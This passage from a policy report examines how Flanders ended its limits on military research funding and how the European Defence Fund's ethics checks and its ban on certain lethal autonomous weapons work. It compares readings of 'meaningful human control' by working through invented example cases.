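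| Since April 2025 (Defence Plan) | Allowed for all types of product | Unchanged |

The ban dated from 1994, although Cops and Vandevoorde give 1995 in one place. According to the Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Advies over de actualisering van de IWT-richtlijn* (2018), the Institute's board unanimously advised in 2007 that the spirit of the ban should also apply to the government's other funding instruments. By 2018 the Institute argued instead that if Flanders chose to invest in military research, the support should be consistent with Flemish policy on security, foreign affairs and arms exports.

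In November 2024 VARIO, the government's advisory council for innovation, urged the government to drop the remaining limits by abandoning the Muyters directive altogether, as the Vlaams Vredesinstituut notes in its advice of 21 January 2025. In its own recommendations that month, the Institute called for a public consultation on strategic autonomy, peace and security, followed by a policy framework that parliament would debate and use to review defence subsidies. It also asked the government to be open about who receives support and to ensure that military research does not take money from civilian research. It did not recommend keeping the excluded categories.

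The government approved its Defence Plan on 4 April, less than three months later, and abolished the directive. VARIO and the Institute agree that Flemish companies have much to offer defence programmes. VARIO concludes that the government should remove obstacles for them, while the Institute wants the rules and oversight to develop along with the funding. The Belgian peace group Vredesactie rejects all EU subsidies for the arms industry, a position the Institute does not share.

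The Defence Plan also increases funding. The Flemish innovation agency VLAIO planned to offer 10 million euros for military research in 2025, rising to at most 50 million in 2029. A separate defence fund of up to 1 billion euros is to get slightly more than half of its capital from private investors. The government has also asked the public investment companies PMV and LRM to actively support defence firms. PMV has its own ethics committee.

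The end of the excluded categories probably changes little for the civilian technology that concerns the Institute, because the exclusions covered guns and ammunition, and Flemish newcomers mostly make sensors, software and components. A project like iMUGS could have received a Flemish subsidy under the Muyters directive unless it involved one of the excluded weapon types. Dual-use projects have also received more Flemish money in total than mainly military ones, though less per recipient. Between 2022 and 2024, 22 organisations shared 4.7 million euros for dual-use projects, while four companies shared 2 million for mainly military projects in 2023 and 2024.

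The regional ethics committee therefore matters more than the list of excluded weapons. It approved all four mainly military projects, which Antwerp Space, Intersoft Electronics, Seyntex and Advionics carried out. Cops and Vandevoorde do not report how many applications it rejected, so the approvals are weak evidence of how strict it is. The committee reviews a project only if no other body has carried out an ethics check. An EDF project that applies for Flemish co-financing has already gone through the EU's screening, and the regional committee would presumably rely on that.

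## How do the Fund's ethics checks and its ban on some autonomous weapons work?

Every application to the European Defence Fund goes through an ethics check, which starts with the applicants' own answers to a questionnaire. The Fund also may not pay for the development of certain lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack people without a human making those decisions. The European Parliament and Council set both rules in the 2021 Regulation, with the ethics check in Article 7 and the weapons ban in Article 10. They have amended the Regulation twice since, but both articles still have their original wording in the consolidated text of 23 December 2025. The amendment agreed in June 2026 mainly concerns other matters.

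### From questionnaire to grant agreement

Article 7 requires every project to comply with EU, national and international law and with the ethical principles they reflect. The consortium first assesses its own proposal using a questionnaire. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for Article 36, an organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons, lists the questionnaire's subjects, including human participants, personal data, the environment and AI. A consortium that plans to use AI must state which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the system advises a human decision-maker, the consortium must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision. Its measures against ethical risks must cover the system's whole life, including the time after deployment. This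 is a demanding requirement for a research consortium, because the army that eventually buys the system decides how to use it.

Commission staff then look for ethical problems themselves. Outside experts join only after this, and only for shortlisted projects, according to the 2023 *Closing note on the Strategic Initiative* by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), a proposal on the funding or reserve list goes to these experts for screening only if the self-assessment or the staff's reading has revealed an ethical issue.

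Ethics screening can end in clearance, conditional clearance or no clearance. A proposal without clearance goes on to a fuller ethics assessment, which can also result in conditions. The Commission writes any conditions into the grant agreement and must reject any proposal that is not ethically acceptable. Ethics is not an award criterion, so a consortium only has to pass the checks and earns no points for a well-designed safeguard.

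Participants must also get approval from a national or local ethics committee or a data protection authority before they start some kinds of work. The Flemish Peace Institute wants universities to set up or strengthen ethics committees, which could give this approval.

Most ethics checks take place before consortia sign the funding agreement. According to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*, the Greens and the Socialists and Democrats tried in 2018 to let the Commission reject a project on ethical grounds after validating it. Article 7 does not include this power, although the Commission says it monitors whether consortia keep to the conditions.

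### Has the Commission ever refused a project?

According to the European Commission, 142 proposals from the 2021, 2022 and 2023 calls went into ethics screening, and six of those went on to a full assessment. Those calls funded 162 projects, so at least 20 received money without any screening by experts. The number is higher if some of the 142 proposals were on the reserve list and never won funding.

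A project on, say, corrosion-resistant materials may raise no ethical question, so this is not necessarily a failure. But much then depends on whether applicants and officials spot a problem at the start. In April 2024 Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that all proposals had undergone an ethics review. That is true only if the self-assessment and the staff's reading count as a review.

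If the Flemish ethics committee relies on the EU's check of a project, it may be relying only on the consortium's own answers and a reading by a Commission official.

Özlem Demirel, a member of the European Parliament for The Left, asked in June 2023 whether the Commission had ever found a project ethically unacceptable. *The European Defence Fund* (Brunet, 2024) reprints Breton's answer, given almost ten months later. He said the Commission had not rejected any proposal that received conditional clearance after an assessment, because the consortia had met the requirements while preparing their grant agreements. His answer leaves out proposals that failed outright, which Demirel's question covered. The monitoring data in the Commission's later evaluation include the number of screenings and assessments but not the number of refusals.

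If no project has been refused, consortia may be fixing the problems in time, or the check may be too lenient. Six assessments are too few to tell which. One of them presumably concerned EPIIC, a 75-million-euro project on cockpits for fighter aircraft whose pilots would also supervise unmanned aircraft. Breton confirmed that EPIIC's grant agreement contains ethical conditions but did not say what they are.

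### Self-assessment and secrecy

Brunet wrote the report for Centre Delàs, a peace research centre in Barcelona, together with ENAAT, a European network of groups that campaign against the arms trade. Brunet calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and doubts that outside experts can reach a different view of a project if they know only what the applicant has declared.

To find out how the checks work, ENAAT asked in May 2024 for all documents on the ethics reviews of the 101 projects from the first two calls. The Commission's defence department treated this as a request for four general documents, pointed out that one was already public and refused to release the other three. ENAAT appealed, and in August the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered the department to hand them over. According to Brunet, they were mostly lists of treaties and references.

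The episode supports the complaint about secrecy, especially since Article 7 requires the Commission to make the procedure as transparent as possible. The charge of box-ticking is harder to prove, because Brunet had access to the official guidance but not to the completed questionnaires. Brunet proposes that independent non-military experts and civilian ethics committees examine every AI system in the Fund's projects.

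The Commission normally publishes the names of those who evaluate EU grant applications, but the names of the current experts are secret by law. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission argued that publication could expose experts to pressure. Because some topics attract few proposals, outsiders might also work out who had judged which project. Member states see the list once a year, and their security agencies vet each expert.

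Between 2021 and 2023 the Commission used a total of 223 experts for the technical, financial and ethical work. All of them need a security clearance. Officials who took part in the Commission's evaluation said this requirement keeps out valuable candidates, such as former defence staff who now work freelance. It probably keeps out many academic ethicists too, since few have another reason to hold a clearance.

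Another concern is whether the experts have interests of their own in the projects. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that its safeguards were stricter than those in other EU programmes. But Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, found in her December 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts of interest* that the Commission relied largely on what candidates declared about themselves and did not systematically ask about shares or family ties. Of about 300 candidates, 52 had declared a possible conflict. O'Reilly's team examined nine cases in which experts had declared one. The Commission had taken the expert off the proposal in all nine, but only two of the files contained a full assessment.

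According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission improves conflict of interest measures for experts evaluating European Defence Fund projects* (2025), the Commission has since agreed to ask candidates about relatives linked to the defence industry and about direct investments in defence companies. It will also keep structured records and use software to search for undeclared conflicts. These changes deal with much of the criticism, but outsiders still cannot check the result because the experts' names remain secret.

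### What the exclusion covers

Article 10 bars funding for any product or technology whose use, development or production is prohibited by international law. It also bars funding to develop "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets. This second ban applies only to "strikes against humans". Early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes" remain eligible.

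The exclusion mentions only development. Since the Regulation treats research projects and development projects separately, a consortium might argue that research into autonomous targeting is still eligible. Turek takes the exclusion to cover research too, which seems the better reading because the clause is in the part of the Regulation that applies to both.

The main difficulty is the word "control", which Santopinto (2024) contrasts with "decision" in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, a note for the French institute IRIS. If the law required a human decision before each attack, a manufacturer could not build a weapon that chooses to kill by itself. Requiring human control allows such a weapon, as long as a supervisor can watch and intervene. The word "possibility" weakens the test further, because the clause requires only that the weapon allow control,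 not that an army exercise it.

The Commission's general guidance on AI for grant applicants supports this reading. Brunet notes that it accepts several forms of oversight, including a human "on the loop", who supervises a system without approving each action. However, "meaningful" must add something to "control". A soldier who has two seconds to stop one of thirty simultaneous attacks can press a button but hardly has meaningful control. The Regulation does not define the boundary, so the Commission and its experts have to decide case by case.

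### Four invented cases

Some projects clearly pass the test, while others depend on how one reads it.

- Software finds targets in drone footage and proposes them to an officer, who decides whether to fire. The project is eligible, because a human makes both decisions. In practice people tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias, so the officer's decision may become a formality. Another manufacturer could also build the software into a weapon that fires by itself.
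- A soldier aims and fires a machine gun on a ground robot by remote control. This is eligible even if the robot drives itself, because the clause concerns choosing and attacking targets, not movement. An armed version of a vehicle like iMUGS would pass on the same basis.
- A munition circles over a battlefield and attacks any tank it recognises, without asking anyone. Tanks have crews, so if "strikes against humans" means strikes that kill people, the clause excludes it. If the phrase means strikes aimed at people, the munition is eligible. Turek connects the phrase with the debate about anti-personnel weapons, whose sensors look for people, and this favours the narrower meaning. If a soldier had to approve each attack, the project would be eligible on either reading.
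- A gun automatically shoots down incoming drones, because no human could react in time. It is eligible because its targets are machines, and it would also qualify as a defensive countermeasure.

The defensive exception matters more for air defence against crewed aircraft, because shooting one down can kill the people on board. Santopinto adds that a defensive system may later be used to attack. Russia has reportedly used the S-300, an air defence missile system, to strike ground targets in Ukraine.

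### How the clause came about

The Commission's 2018 proposal did not exclude autonomous weapons. It mentioned them only in a recital, a non-binding introductory paragraph, which made funding for them subject to developments in international law. In September 2018 the European Parliament called for an international ban on such weapons and wanted the binding text to exclude them from funding. That December it adopted its position for the talks with governments by 337 votes to 178, with 109 abstentions. Turek traces the changes in wording.

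| Version | Status | Weapons concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2018 | Recital | Designed for lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions" |
| Parliament's first amendment | Binding exclusion | Without "meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets" |
| Regulation, 2021 | Binding exclusion | Without the possibility for such control, in strikes against humans; defensive systems exempt |

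Governments resisted the word "meaningful" and preferred "sufficient" human control, according to Santopinto, who suspects that they wanted a less restrictive rule. Parliament won this argument, and all 27 governments voted for the Regulation, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks.

The final text is still narrower than Parliament's first amendment. A weapon now only has to make control possible to avoid the ban, the ban no longer covers attacks on objects, and there is an exception for defence. It is unclear which side asked for each change. Parliament's own 2018 resolution had left autonomous air defence out of its definition of these weapons, so the exception was hardly a defeat for Parliament.

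### How much the exclusion achieves

Turek describes the Regulation as the first legally binding act at international level that explicitly addresses autonomy in weapons. On this view, it matters mainly as a precedent, because governments that call such a rule unworkable at the United Nations have accepted one in EU law. This is a fair point, but the rule restricts only EU spending, so member states may still develop the same weapons with their own money.

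Turek also infers that EU lawmakers thought existing international law was insufficient, since otherwise they would not have needed a separate clause. This inference is less convincing, because lawmakers often add specific clauses for clarity or to reassure critics.

Santopinto expects such ambiguous concepts to have little effect on what companies develop, and thinks the EU could legally fund autonomous lethal technology if it wanted to. But he found no indication, as of April 2024, that the EU had done so. This is only moderately reassuring, because the Commission discloses so little about individual projects. In the answers that Brunet reprints, the Commission ruled out AI in EuroHAPS, a project on surveillance airships and balloons, and new unmanned vehicles in FAMOUS2, a project on armoured vehicles. It was vaguer about EICACS, an air combat project that is to produce guidance on developing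 and validating AI functions, including some that are critical to a mission. The Commission did not specify what those functions would do.

Turek recommends that governments invite the Fund's officials to international talks to explain how they apply the test of meaningful human control. Their explanation would also show whether Santopinto's worry is justified. Turek, Santopinto and Brunet do not speak for the Flemish Peace Institute.

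The exclusion applies only to the Fund, so the proposed competitiveness fund will need its own if it takes over military research after 2027. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The experts have two years to draft them, so the text may not be ready until after the Fund has ended. A binding prohibition would then restrict EU grants automatically only if the new programme keeps the Fund's general bar on weapons that international law prohibits.
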